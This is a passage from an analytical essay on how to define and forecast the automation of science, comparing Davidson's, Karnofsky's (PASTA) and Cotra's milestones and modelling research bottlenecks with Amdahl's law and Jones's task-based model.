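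Standing is harder to deal with. A scientist can persuade a funder over the phone, so persuasion is a cognitive task by Davidson's definition, but whether an AI can do it depends partly on whether the funder will listen to a machine. Reviewing an ethics application is also cognitive work, and an AI might do it better than the ethics board, but its approval would not allow a study to go ahead unless someone had given it that authority. The same is true of a brilliant graduate student, which suggests that standing is not an ability in people either. A forecaster can leave standing out or assume that others treat the AI as they would an equally competent person, but has to make that choice clear in the definition.

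Musslick and colleagues also give reasons why people perhaps should stay involved. What society needs from science changes, and they think people should arguably always monitor whether research serves those needs. They add that more accurate predictions can come with less human understanding. If basic science exists so that people can understand the world, a machine that correctly predicts new materials for reasons nobody can follow doesn't serve that purpose. That may be a good reason not to automate science fully, but people need to know roughly what automated science is before they can decide against it. Even when scientists are human, their readers have to do the understanding themselves, with the help of the explanations the scientists write. An AI could also write such explanations, well or badly.

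### A scientist without a laboratory

Defenders of a narrow definition have a reply to the complaint that it leaves out the laboratory. A chemist whose laboratory burns down is still a chemist, because she has lost the opportunity to do chemistry but not the ability. In the same way, an AI without a laboratory might have the ability to do science and lack only the opportunity.

Defining automated science by the thinking it involves works well against objections about waiting. An astronomer who waits six months for telescope time does not become a worse astronomer, and the same should be true of an AI that has to wait.

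Defining automated science by the thinking it involves works less well for physical work. A chemist without a laboratory could run the experiment in a borrowed one, whereas an AI without a robot would need someone to do the handling. The AI is more like a senior scientist who has not touched a pipette for years, who is still a scientist but relies on staff who do more than follow orders. If a technician notices mould in a dish and mentions it, the discovery is partly the technician's. A fair test of the AI would therefore have to specify whether the technicians only carry out instructions and answer questions, or also use their own judgement.

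Evidence is also a problem. People know that the chemist can do chemistry because they saw the chemist do it before the fire. An AI that has never directed an experiment has no such record, and success with other people's data might not carry over to directing experiments. The AI might still have the ability, but nobody could be confident that the milestone had arrived until someone tested the AI in a laboratory.

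The reply's main limitation is that it can't show that science has been automated, as the milestone requires. It can show only that an AI without a laboratory is a scientist. If every laboratory burned down, there would still be plenty of scientists but very little experimental science.

### Vague, incomplete or ill-defined

Calling a definition bad can mean at least three things. A definition is vague if it has unclear borderline cases, like "tall". It is incomplete if it leaves out something its purpose requires, like a quote for building a house that doesn't include the roof. And it is ill-defined if there is no fact of the matter about what it describes, like the spot where a rainbow touches the ground, which is different for everyone who looks.

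Davidson's definition is vague. He accepts that measuring the percentage of tasks AI could do would take many arbitrary judgement calls, but he denies that this makes the percentage meaningless, and notes that economists have tried to measure it. The vagueness is a problem for a forecast that gives a precise date, but much less of one for a forecast that AI will go from doing hardly any of the thinking to doing nearly all of it, because people could tell those two situations apart without agreeing about the plumber's bolts.

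A definition of automated science that covers only thinking is also incomplete, and the bottlenecks are good evidence of this. Someone has to breed the mice, repair the microscope and rule on the protocol. PASTA includes that work, so a forecaster who used a narrow definition to put a date on PASTA would probably be forecasting an earlier event. Davidson's growth model ignores physical labour, and he writes that a better model would treat the automation of that labour by robots as a separate process. A wide definition tries to include the missing work, but other purposes may not require it. For example, someone who wants to know when AI could take over data analysts' jobs does not need a definition that includes breeding mice.

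But only some bottlenecks show that the definition leaves something out. Breeding mice is work, so a definition of automated science should include it. The definition can omit the weeks the mice take to grow, because no scientist does the growing and there is nothing for AI to take over. Slow growth may well be a reason to doubt that research will go much faster, which is the prediction objection, but it is no reason to change the definition.

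A bottleneck also can't show that the milestone is ill-defined. A critic who complains that brain recordings hold up a project has to know what making a recording involves and when one is finished. The argument from subjective judgement comes closer. If the choice of important questions were purely a matter of taste, there might be no fact about whether an AI was good at it. But that argument doesn't depend on delay, and would be just as strong if every experiment took one second. It would also apply to people. If there is no fact about whether an AI has good scientific judgement, there is no fact about whether Fleming had it, and critics who want to keep scientists in charge because of their judgement can hardly accept that.

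## Definitions that include experiments and institutions

If a definition of automated science leaves out laboratory work, the simplest repair is to add it. Defenders of the milestone can reply that they always meant all the work of science, not just the thinking. By that definition, an AI that can't breed the mice or get the protocol approved has not automated science yet, and bottlenecks only show how far AI still has to go.

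Many scientists would find a wide definition more natural than one limited to thinking. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with scientists about the physical side of their work. They did not see reasoning as separable from its practical conditions, and many of their difficulties came from keeping those conditions stable. They wanted AI tools to protect this stability more than they wanted speed. Under a wide definition, the work of keeping conditions stable is part of science.

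### What the wide definitions cover

Karnofsky's 2016 list of routes to transformative AI included AI capable of "fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans". He required only that the AI be able to work without people, and noted that people and AI together might make even faster progress.

The rest of his sentence requires the AI to do all this in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of a change as large as the industrial revolution. An AI that could do everything a chemist does, but only ever made small improvements to existing products, would not qualify. Because the definition depends on outcomes as well as ability, people might have to wait decades to find out whether an AI had met it.

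PASTA drops the condition about the industrial revolution and includes more people's work, because it covers the human activities that progress needs, whoever does them. These include the work of people who may not be scientists, such as technicians who load centrifuges, clerks who order chemicals and lawyers on ethics committees. Read literally, PASTA even includes the patients, since the thousands of people who take an osteoporosis drug for several years are doing something the research needs, and no AI can take the drug for them. A sensible forecaster would treat patients as subjects of the experiment rather than staff, but the definition doesn't make that distinction.

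Cotra proposed the widest of the three definitions on January 5, 2026, as an alternative to AGI. A "self-sufficient AI population" is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. They might have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. Cotra thinks they would also have to discover new science, because supplies would run out and conditions would change.

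This milestone depends on what people have let AI do, as well as on what it can do. If AI could run power stations but people had kept that job for themselves, the AI systems might not outlast people. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their own work as fast as they can. She also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Anyone who thinks otherwise has an important disagreement with her, and she wants the forecast to reveal it.

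People with very different expectations can use this definition. Cotra debated it with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, and neither complained that it was unclear what would count. Cotra thought a self-sufficient population was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, gave a median of fifty years, and thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. They argued about how good robots' hands are, what robots cost to repair, and how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories from textbooks if everyone who worked in them disappeared.

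Cotra expects a confusing period in which AI does most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are, which would make it hard to say exactly when the milestone is reached. Still, the debate is good evidence that a definition can include physical work and deployment without becoming ill-defined.

However, a self-sufficient AI population is not the same as automated science. It needs only the science that keeps it going, so it could exist while cancer research went no faster than before. The definition also treats permission oddly, because no regulators remain after everyone has died. Permission therefore matters only beforehand, while people are deciding what to build.

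Cotra chooses different milestones for different purposes. She calls this one "a pretty late milestone" and suggests easier versions. In one, a thousand people with no special skills keep the AI systems going, wearing cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee thought such an arrangement might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people.

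### Five kinds of bottleneck

Whether a wide definition deals with a bottleneck depends on what is holding the research up. AI may be unable to do a task, or people may not permit or trust it to do a task that it could do. Equipment or materials may be scarce. A natural process may be slow. Or one step may depend on the result of another, so the two can't happen at once.

One automated laboratory ran into all five. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The method is to break bacteria open, mix the contents with DNA and chemicals, and let proteins form in the mixture. GPT-5 designed the recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next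 batch. After six rounds and nearly 30,000 recipes, the cost of making a test protein had fallen to $422 a gram, from a previous best of $698.

GPT-5 and the robots still needed people to prepare the ingredients and to load and unload the machines. When GPT-5 flagged that repeated measurements disagreed too much, Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed some of them. Partway through, they also switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. They retested some of the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from tests in tubes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that reporting only the hours a system runs unattended can hide this kind of work.

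A wide definition of the milestone can include all of these jobs, since people do each of them. The milestone then arrives only when AI can do them too, so forecasters have to predict a later date.

Automation is also leaving fewer jobs for people. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) notes that in most automated laboratories a person still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth doing. In Boston, though, software checked whether the robots could carry out each design, and only two of the 480 plates they ran had basic design errors.

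Permission and trust are harder to include in a definition. The team chose to have the staff in Boston write the robots' operating instructions so that GPT-5 could focus on the biology. The project therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have written them.

National research facilities, where many groups share expensive equipment, are a clearer case. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes a scale of automation for them. At the top level, an AI system forms the hypothesis, runs the experiment and revises its model without supervision. The paper reports that a laboratory called A-Lab has already worked this way, but calls the same arrangement "an unacceptable operational risk" for shared facilities, where failures are expensive and each visiting group has different aims. The same AI might therefore be allowed to do all the work at a laboratory like A-Lab but only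 some of it at a shared facility.

A forecaster can define the milestone without requiring that people actually let AI do the work, as Davidson does, or include that requirement, as Cotra does. Cotra's definition is legitimate, but forecasting when it will be met also requires predicting the decisions of managers and lawmakers, which progress in AI does not determine.

Including institutions in the definition can also produce strange results. Suppose AI did everything in drug development except the final approval of a drug, which the law reserved for a human official who took an afternoon over it. If the definition allowed no exceptions, drug development would not count as automated, even though the official hardly slowed it down.

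Scarcity is only partly due to a shortage of labor. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made the recipes cheaper, but the team left most of them out because they were not available to buy. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubators for up to 30 hours instead of the usual 20. People make enzymes and build incubators, so a wide definition can require AI to do this too. But then it should also include the suppliers' suppliers, and soon covers something close to Cotra's mines and chip factories.

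A definition that lists activities doesn't specify how much of anything will be available. An AI can know how to build a microscope without having a hundred of them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory that has millions of hours of AI work available but makes little progress, because it can't run enough experiments or review enough results to keep up. That AI might still be able to do every job in the laboratory. A forecaster could add the condition that the laboratory has as much equipment as the AI can use, but that would be a forecast about investment as well as AI.

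### Waiting, and steps in a fixed order

The mixtures in Boston usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours while the proteins formed. This waiting is not human work, and neither are the weeks that mice take to grow, so even the broadest list of human activities leaves both out.

In this project, though, the natural process was not the main delay. If the staff had been able to put all the plates for each round into incubators at once, six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days, but the project took six months. The 20 hours was not fixed either. The team incubated some plates for only six hours, while shaking them, when that suited the available equipment. A critic who points to a slow natural process needs to show that it takes up much of the time and that nobody can shorten it.

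Defenders argue that AI would be good at shortening the time experiments take. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, lists several ways thinking could replace waiting. An AI might find the answer in old data or think of a quicker test. It might run many unreliable tests side by side, or combine several experiments and untangle the results. It might also skip the test and build something that works whatever the answer is. According to the website, engineers did this by giving GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't.

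These are good reasons to think some delays are shorter than they look. But the website's best examples come from physics, where a theory can explain a great deal from a few observations, and they don't answer Teslo's point that predicting the results of drug trials takes data from trials. The Human Genome Project, which the website cites as having removed its own bottlenecks, finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Even according to the website, a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

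A wide definition can include the search for a quicker test, because scientists do that now, but it can't include the wait that remains once AI has found the quickest possible test.

Sequential steps are a separate problem, because they would cause delay even if each were quick. In Boston, GPT-5 designed each new round of experiments using the results of earlier ones, so more copies of GPT-5 could not have started the next round early. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the project, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that in much of the life sciences "the bottleneck is iteration", meaning this cycle of running experiments and learning from them.

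A wide definition doesn't cover this kind of delay, because the delay comes from the order in which people do their jobs rather than from any one job. But AI can sometimes reduce the number of rounds by making each one larger. GPT-5 designed the opening round without any earlier results, and the robots tested 7,502 recipes. Reducing the number of rounds would be much harder with a cancer drug, which researchers test in cells, animals and people, as Jones describes. They test a drug in animals partly to decide whether it is safe to give to people, so the animal tests have to come first.

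Many actual bottlenecks have several causes. Blekhman says that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and longer if they need to have a rare characteristic. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could help by matching patients to trials, so that staff would not have to read through medical records themselves. A wide definition can easily include reading the records, and the forecaster can choose to include permission to read them. But AI can't find more patients than exist, and it can't recruit people before they fall ill. To know whether slow recruitment is a problem for the definition, we would have to know which of these causes is responsible for the delay.

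### The weak point Karnofsky saw

Karnofsky had raised several of these problems himself. On October 28, 2021, he published *Weak point in “most important century”* on his blog, Cold Takes. The post described what he then considered the weakest point in "most important century", the series of essays that had introduced PASTA.

Karnofsky still thought that if AI could automate everything needed for scientific and technological progress, progress would accelerate dramatically. But if it could automate only 99%, he thought it plausible that the remaining 1% would hold up the rest and lead to "dramatically less growth". For example, AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get clearance from regulators. How much less growth there would be depends on what the 1% consists of.

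He added that even AI systems that could do everything people do might have to wait for experimental results, which "could slow them down a lot". This is a more serious problem for the forecast than the missing 1%, because it means PASTA could arrive without the acceleration.

Karnofsky also worried about the survey of AI researchers he had cited seven weeks earlier in his essay on timelines. Respondents had estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, this covers laboratory technicians and regulators as well as scientists. But the respondents may have pictured something slightly weaker, or machines as clever as people that still couldn't do some important jobs in practice, for example because people didn't instinctively trust them. In either case, they would have been dating something that might have much less effect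 on the world. This weakens his earlier argument that the survey's figure was, if anything, too low.

Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, checked whether Karnofsky's main sources describe something at least as capable as PASTA, and mostly agreed that they do. But their comparison shows that the sources define the event quite differently. The survey covered every task. The estimate based on the cost of training a brain-sized model was for AI that would raise world growth to 20% or 30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. The estimate based on how long people had been trying to build AI was for computer programs that could do "virtually any cognitive task" as well and as cheaply as a person.

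Simon and Vasco thought that such programs would still bring about PASTA, although they noted that this definition puts less emphasis on physical machines. That seems generous, because a program could do any cognitive task and still be unable to load a centrifuge. We also can't tell what the survey respondents had in mind by comparing definitions.

Karnofsky accepted the objection as "about right as stated", agreeing that the consequences he had described would require extreme automation, in which people kept only a small set of tasks. He also admitted that he had not explained how each necessary activity could become fast or automatic.

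His main defence was that only a few industries would need to be automated so thoroughly. It might be enough for AI to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are plentiful. Each of these could help produce more of the others, so the supply of energy, materials and computing power might grow explosively even if people still ran the rest of the economy. He thought this could give AI with harmful goals access to dangerous amounts of energy and materials, or lead to "digital people", something like human minds running on computers.

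This is a strong reply to objections based on medicine. Testing a solar panel doesn't require following 10,000 patients for five years or getting approval from an ethics committee. But it is doubtful whether a few industries could be separated from all the others. In a joint interview with Cotra, Lee gave the example of a resource that comes only from a mine in Chile. If robots could do 99% of the work there, someone would still have to be at the mine to do the rest, and the same would be true in many other places. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to learn most of these jobs eventually. Space probes are also a surprising choice, since they are the website's own example of a technology that engineers can't cheaply experiment with.

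Digital people would require neuroscience as well as engineering. Karnofsky suggested that AI might run the experiments virtually, or learn much faster from real ones. But the critics doubt that AI can do without slow biological experiments.

His reply also means that the date of PASTA is no longer the important date to forecast, because AI that ran a few industries by itself might transform the world without automating most of science.

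Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not thoroughly shown that AI could cause an explosion of progress without running into bottlenecks, and he hoped someone would examine the question properly. He expected the answer to support him, partly because so few industries would need full automation and partly because of his conversations with informed people. He granted that these reasons were less satisfying than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

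### The dilemma for wide definitions

Karnofsky's post describes PASTA as automating human activities, but its list of activities that would need to be quick or automated includes "running experiments and waiting for them to finish". Having a machine wait instead of a person would help only if the wait became shorter. The milestone would then depend on how long experiments take as well as on what the AI can do.

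Anyone who proposes a wide definition therefore has to decide whether it lists only activities or also requires that nothing slow the work down.

If the definition lists only activities, AI could meet it without speeding research up much. For example, machines working at human speed could take over the whole 100-day project and still need 100 days. In Jones's model, machines can take over every research task without increasing the rate of progress if they are only just good enough to be worth using in place of people. Whether automation would accelerate research is then an open empirical question, and the prediction objection is as strong as before.

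If the definition also requires that nothing slow the work down, including equipment shortages, regulators and the time cells take to grow, then reaching the milestone implies acceleration. But a critic who doubted that AI would speed up osteoporosis research will now doubt that the milestone will ever be reached. To persuade the critic, the forecaster still has to explain what will replace a trial that takes three to five years.

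Including experiments and institutions in the definition also deprives the forecaster of much of the evidence for the date. Trends in AI capabilities and estimates of training costs may help to predict when AI will be able to do scientists' work, but they are much less help in predicting when regulators will accept shorter trials or how quickly anyone can build more laboratories. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all the activities by 2060 need not think an explosion of progress is equally likely by then. A forecast that takes its date from the narrower definition and its consequences from the broader one can look much better supported than it is.

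PASTA's wording does not make clear which definition Karnofsky intended, because it refers to the activities needed to "speed up" progress without specifying by how much. AI could speed up progress slightly without removing most bottlenecks, but if the increase has to be enormous, the activities "needed" could include almost anything that limits progress.

A forecaster can make the definition more precise without guaranteeing the result. The definition could require AI to do everything that people in a field do, at ten times their speed and with ten times their equipment, but leave natural processes and the order of the steps unchanged. The field's speedup would then depend on how much of its time is spent waiting, which researchers can try to measure.

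Cotra's milestone avoids the dilemma in another way. It includes deployment but not speed, since the AI systems must be able to keep making copies of themselves, however slowly. She expects that they would quickly train much more capable successors, but she deliberately left this out of the definition, so it remains a prediction that could be wrong.

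## How much faster research goes when its tasks are automated

If AI systems take over most of a laboratory's work, its speed will depend on the steps that remain. These may take years or hardly any time, and spending more money on them may or may not help. Simple estimates of the speedup range from almost none to many thousandfold, partly because people can mean very different things by "99% automated" research.

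### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation uses Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up part of it. Duraisamy and Blekhman both apply it to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the research speed multiple (how many times faster research goes than before) is:

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

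In the 100-day project, f is 0.6, and the 40 days of waiting keep the multiple below 1/0.4, or 2.5, however large S becomes. Speeding up the thinking tenfold makes the project 2.2 times as fast, and speeding it up a thousandfold saves only about six more days. The whole project could go ten times as fast only if waiting took up no more than ten of the original 100 days.

The law treats the 40 days as fixed, but better thinking might reduce them. Suppose they consist of four rounds of experiments lasting ten days each, and an AI system chooses its experiments so well that it needs only two rounds. If it also thinks instantly, the project takes 20 days and goes five times as fast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that AI researchers similarly hoped more thinking could draw more insight from a limited number of experiments in their own field. But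 this only helps up to a point. A participant in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* also allows for well-chosen experiments, but argues that the fastest part of a process can't set the speed of the whole.

Amdahl's law also does not account for cost. When automation makes thinking cheap as well as fast, a laboratory can spend the savings on the work that is not automated.

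### Jones's model

Jones's 2025 paper models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many research tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. People can do any of the tasks, and the laboratory uses a machine only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would.

AI can then improve in two ways. It can take over tasks that people do now, or it can get better at the tasks that machines do. If machines become infinitely productive, so that their work costs nothing and takes no time, the research speed multiple reaches a limit:

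(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

- ρ is the share of people's present tasks that people still do afterwards. If AI takes over a quarter of them, ρ is 0.75.
- s is the share of the research budget that goes on machines and other non-labour costs at the start.
- θ measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones assumes that it is below zero, which means that research needs every task. The lower θ is, the closer the tasks come to being like the wheels and frame of a bicycle, where extra wheels are useless without extra frames.
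- b is a number calculated from θ, which keeps the formula short.

Economists often express θ as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − θ). An elasticity below one means every input is essential. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives an elasticity of one half.

At θ = −1, overall productivity is the harmonic mean of the tasks' productivities, an average that depends mainly on the lowest values. *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, illustrates this with cancer research. If every task starts with a productivity of one and half of them then become infinitely productive, the harmonic mean only rises to two, because the other tasks still limit the whole. An ordinary average would become infinite.

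The laboratory can do somewhat better than this by moving money from machines to people. In American and international figures, pay is about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones sets s at one third. In the model, this is as if people's tasks also took two-thirds of the time. If machines become infinitely productive while people keep all their tasks, Amdahl's law implies that research goes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the machines' third of the budget on people, which gives it 1.5 times as much labour and gets their tasks done 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two gains make research 2.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5).

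The formula gives the same answer. At θ = −1, b is one half, so the exponent is −2. With ρ at 1, the limit on the multiple is (2/3)⁻², or 2.25. If AI takes over 25% of people's tasks, ρ falls to 0.75 and the limit rises to 4. If it takes over 90%, ρ falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to 225.

Even a speed-up of 2.25 times may be too high an estimate for AI that takes over no new human tasks, because the figure requires microscopes, buildings and chemicals to improve as much as the AI does. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks and becomes infinitely good at those, Jones calculates that research goes 1.44 times as fast.

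### Full automation and a tenfold gain

Jones also considers machines that take over all of people's tasks without becoming more productive than today's machines. Research then goes 2.25 times as fast, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. He assumes that machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the budget, which at θ = −1 means that they get four times as much done per dollar as people. Switching to machines would therefore have made research four times as fast if people had been doing everything, but the gain is smaller because machines were already doing half of the tasks.

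The table applies Jones's formula to other combinations, with θ = −1 and the same starting point. Each figure is a research speed multiple.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
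| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 21 | 188 | 22,500 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

A tenfold gain becomes possible once AI takes over about half of people's tasks, but only if the machines are almost infinitely productive. Jones finds that machines about 100 times as productive as now are enough if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, and machines about ten times as productive are enough if it takes over 80%.

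In this model, full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for research to go ten times as fast. AI could take over every task and only slightly more than double the speed, or research could go 14 times as fast while people still did a tenth of their present tasks. To predict research speed, a forecaster therefore needs to know both how many tasks the machines will take over and how much more they will get done per dollar.

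This gives critics of the milestone a good argument, but it doesn't make the milestone irrelevant. The same improvement in machines speeds up research more when people have fewer tasks left. Machines ten times as productive as now make research 1.7 times as fast if people keep all their tasks, and 22.5 times as fast if they keep none.

All these figures describe how fast research goes at first. Jones notes that if each discovery makes the next one harder, the lasting gain will be smaller than the initial one. He cites evidence of this from computer chips, and expects AI's effect on such steadily improving technologies to fade. A laboratory that suddenly worked ten times as fast might also use up the easier problems in its field ten times as fast.

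### The last 1%

Karnofsky worried that after 99% automation, the remaining 1% might hold back everything else. Jones does not calculate this case, but we can apply his formula to it. If s is one third and ρ is 0.01, ρ(1 − s) is 1/150. At θ = −1, the limit is 150 squared, or 22,500.

If θ falls indefinitely, b approaches one and the limit falls to 150. If 1% of each project's time cannot be shortened, Amdahl's law gives a limit of 100. These three results are calculations from the two formulas, not findings about any actual field.

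Even the lowest of them would be an enormous acceleration, so Karnofsky's worry looks exaggerated. If machines were only ten times as productive as now, the last 1% would hardly matter, since research would go 21 times as fast with it and 22.5 times as fast without it. The last 1% limits research severely only when machines become so productive that almost nothing else takes any time or money.

A small share of tasks can take up a large share of the time. In a 100-day project with 100 tasks, one task, waiting for cells to grow, might take 40 days. If AI did the other 99 instantly, 99% of the tasks would be automated, but the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. In an osteoporosis trial that follows patients for three to five years, the follow-up could take longer than all the other tasks together. How much the last 1% matters therefore depends on whether it is 1% of the tasks, the cost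 or the time.

The figure of 22,500 also depends on moving people to the tasks that aren't automated. At θ = −1, those tasks account for 1/150 of the original time, so the laboratory would go 150 times as fast without moving anyone. It gets the other factor of 150 by spending its whole budget on those tasks. As θ approaches negative infinity, all of the gain comes from this change in spending, because extra machine output is useless without more human work. In that limit, automating 99% of the work would make research no faster if the laboratory couldn't put more people on the remaining tasks.

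### Moving money, moving people and waiting

A laboratory can often speed up human work by paying for more of it. If loading samples is the only job left for people, the laboratory can hire more technicians and buy more benches with the money it used to spend on data analysis. But it can't shorten the wait for cells to grow by buying a second incubator, which grows more cells but doesn't grow them faster. Extra incubators speed up a field only when its experiments can run side by side.

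Jones's formula doesn't allow for this limit. In his model, doubling the research budget doubles the initial rate of progress, however large the budget already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that no research field works like this. Trammell points out that doubling everything in a factory can at least double its output of the same goods. If two research teams do the same work, the second copy of their paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results.

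His example is a project to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A project can therefore use only so much research effort at any given time. Better tools can raise that limit. An accurate simulation of the factory, for example, would let the engineers run many of the tests in parallel.

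Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share notes instantly. He thinks this could produce a large one-off increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. This suggests that AI teams could be much larger than human teams, but not that their size would be unlimited.

Jones also assumes that laboratories can hire as many people as they can pay for without driving up wages. He thinks this is a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy, so laboratories have little effect on wages in general.

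This seems less reasonable when AI has taken over 99% of people's tasks. Pay would rise from two-thirds of the budget to nearly all of it, so the laboratory would employ about 1.5 times as many people as before. They would all be working on the remaining hundredth of the old tasks, so each task would have about 150 times as many people. If one of those tasks were lowering electrodes into brains, the laboratory would need about 150 times as many people who could do it.

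Like Davidson, Jones assumes that people can switch tasks at once. But a former data analyst might need years of training to work on the electrodes, and people who already had the skill could ask for much higher pay. In his talk, Jones himself expects payments to go to "the thing that is hard". Paying the same people more would use up some of the budget without implanting any more electrodes. The figure of 22,500 should therefore not be taken as a forecast for any laboratory.

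### The evidence about θ

Jones's main evidence that θ is close to −1 is a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They estimated how different inputs to research combined to produce results in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ appeared to be negative in every field, and was about −1 in the median field.

However, the inputs that varied in the study were people, not machines. The study is good evidence about how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak colleague, but it doesn't directly test whether a million computer simulations can make up for a shortage of animal experiments. Jones acknowledges the difference but thinks the same principles apply. Even if they do, researchers differ from one another much less than an infinitely productive machine would differ from a person, so applying the estimate to such machines extrapolates far beyond the data.

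The largest figures depend heavily on θ. At θ = −1/2, which Jones also considers, the limit from automating 99% of people's tasks would be more than three million instead of 22,500. At θ = −2 it would be about 1,800. Because a modest error in θ changes the result by a factor of ten or a hundred, it would be unwise to rely on any of these figures.

Jones also suggests a test that doesn't require a statistical estimate. If researchers become vastly better at an important task and progress hardly speeds up, other tasks must be holding it back. For example, a computer can run a regression (a standard statistical analysis) on a million observations in seconds, which would take Jones a lifetime by hand. Economists spend much of their time analysing data, yet he doubts that they now learn about the economy ten times as fast as they did before statistical software.

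He makes similar points about telescopes and microscopes. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, but knowing a protein's shape is only one step in designing a drug.

These examples show that making one task vastly easier doesn't necessarily transform a field. They are much weaker evidence that θ is −1 rather than, say, −3, because either value could explain a modest gain. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. Progress might also have slowed without computers, if economists were running out of questions they could answer by hand.

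Another recent model has no ceiling of this kind. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of these stages to get the productivity of the whole. They warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back the gains from AI for a long time. But in their model, making design a thousand times as productive makes science a thousand times as productive, even if testing is as slow as ever. A slow stage lowers the productivity of the whole but doesn't limit how much improvements in other stages can raise it. Jones's model would behave the same way if θ were zero.

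Researchers could get better evidence by varying how much of each task a project includes and measuring the effect on its results. Jones suggests doing this with the tests that AI companies already use to measure their systems. An experiment useful for forecasting laboratory science would have to include laboratory work, which would make it much slower and more expensive than testing an AI on a computer.

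### Mathematics and drug development

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that it took them 88 hours.

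If all the agents worked throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or a century without a break, in less than four days. They could do this partly because the work needed no cells, patients or telescope time. The proof was also in a form that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, could check, so the agents didn't have to wait for a person to find their mistakes.

*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) describes the start of a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico found with the help of AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Ten thousand AI agents could speed up the search for a proof by working in parallel, but they couldn't shorten the wait to see how a patient's lungs will be in a year.

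Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, attributes the contrast to how each field tests its ideas. AI has made it much easier to choose a promising molecule from billions of candidates, but testing a drug in people still takes more than ten years and costs about $2 billion. In software, the tests also run on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle of design and testing thousands of times. Mathematics has the same advantage when a program can check the proofs.

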